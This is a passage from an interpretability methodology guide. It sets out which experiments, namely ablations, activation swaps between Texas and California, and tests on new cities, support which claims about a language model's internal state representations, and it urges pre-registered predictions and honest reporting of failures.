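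| Removing that information lowers accuracy on capitals, and removing random directions of the same size doesn't | "On these prompts, the answer depends on information about the state" |
| Changing Texas to California in the activations changes "Austin" to "Sacramento" | "On these prompts, the model uses a representation of the state to name the capital" |
| The same kind of swap has the predicted effect on new cities and new questions | "In this model, a representation of the state helps to answer a range of questions about it" |

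The first row includes a comparison with token embeddings because the embedding of "Dallas" may already contain information about Texas. The word "before" requires separate evidence, so the researcher should make the swap at a layer where the capital isn't yet decodable. The experiments on Haiku meet the third row's requirements for the Dallas prompt.

For the last row, the researcher should write down predictions before running the model. A good prompt is "the largest city in the state containing Dallas is", where the normal answer is "Houston". If the model uses a general representation of the state, changing Texas to California in that representation should produce "Los Angeles". A feature that only links California to its capital would not have this effect. As another test, the researcher can use the probe to find cities that the model already places in the wrong state, and predict which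 wrong capital it will give for each.

The report should include the failures. If the swap works for 34 of 40 new cities, the claim should give that figure and list the other six. The model may have learned a direct link from those six cities to their capitals. The researcher can test this by checking whether the cities appear alongside their capitals unusually often in ordinary text.
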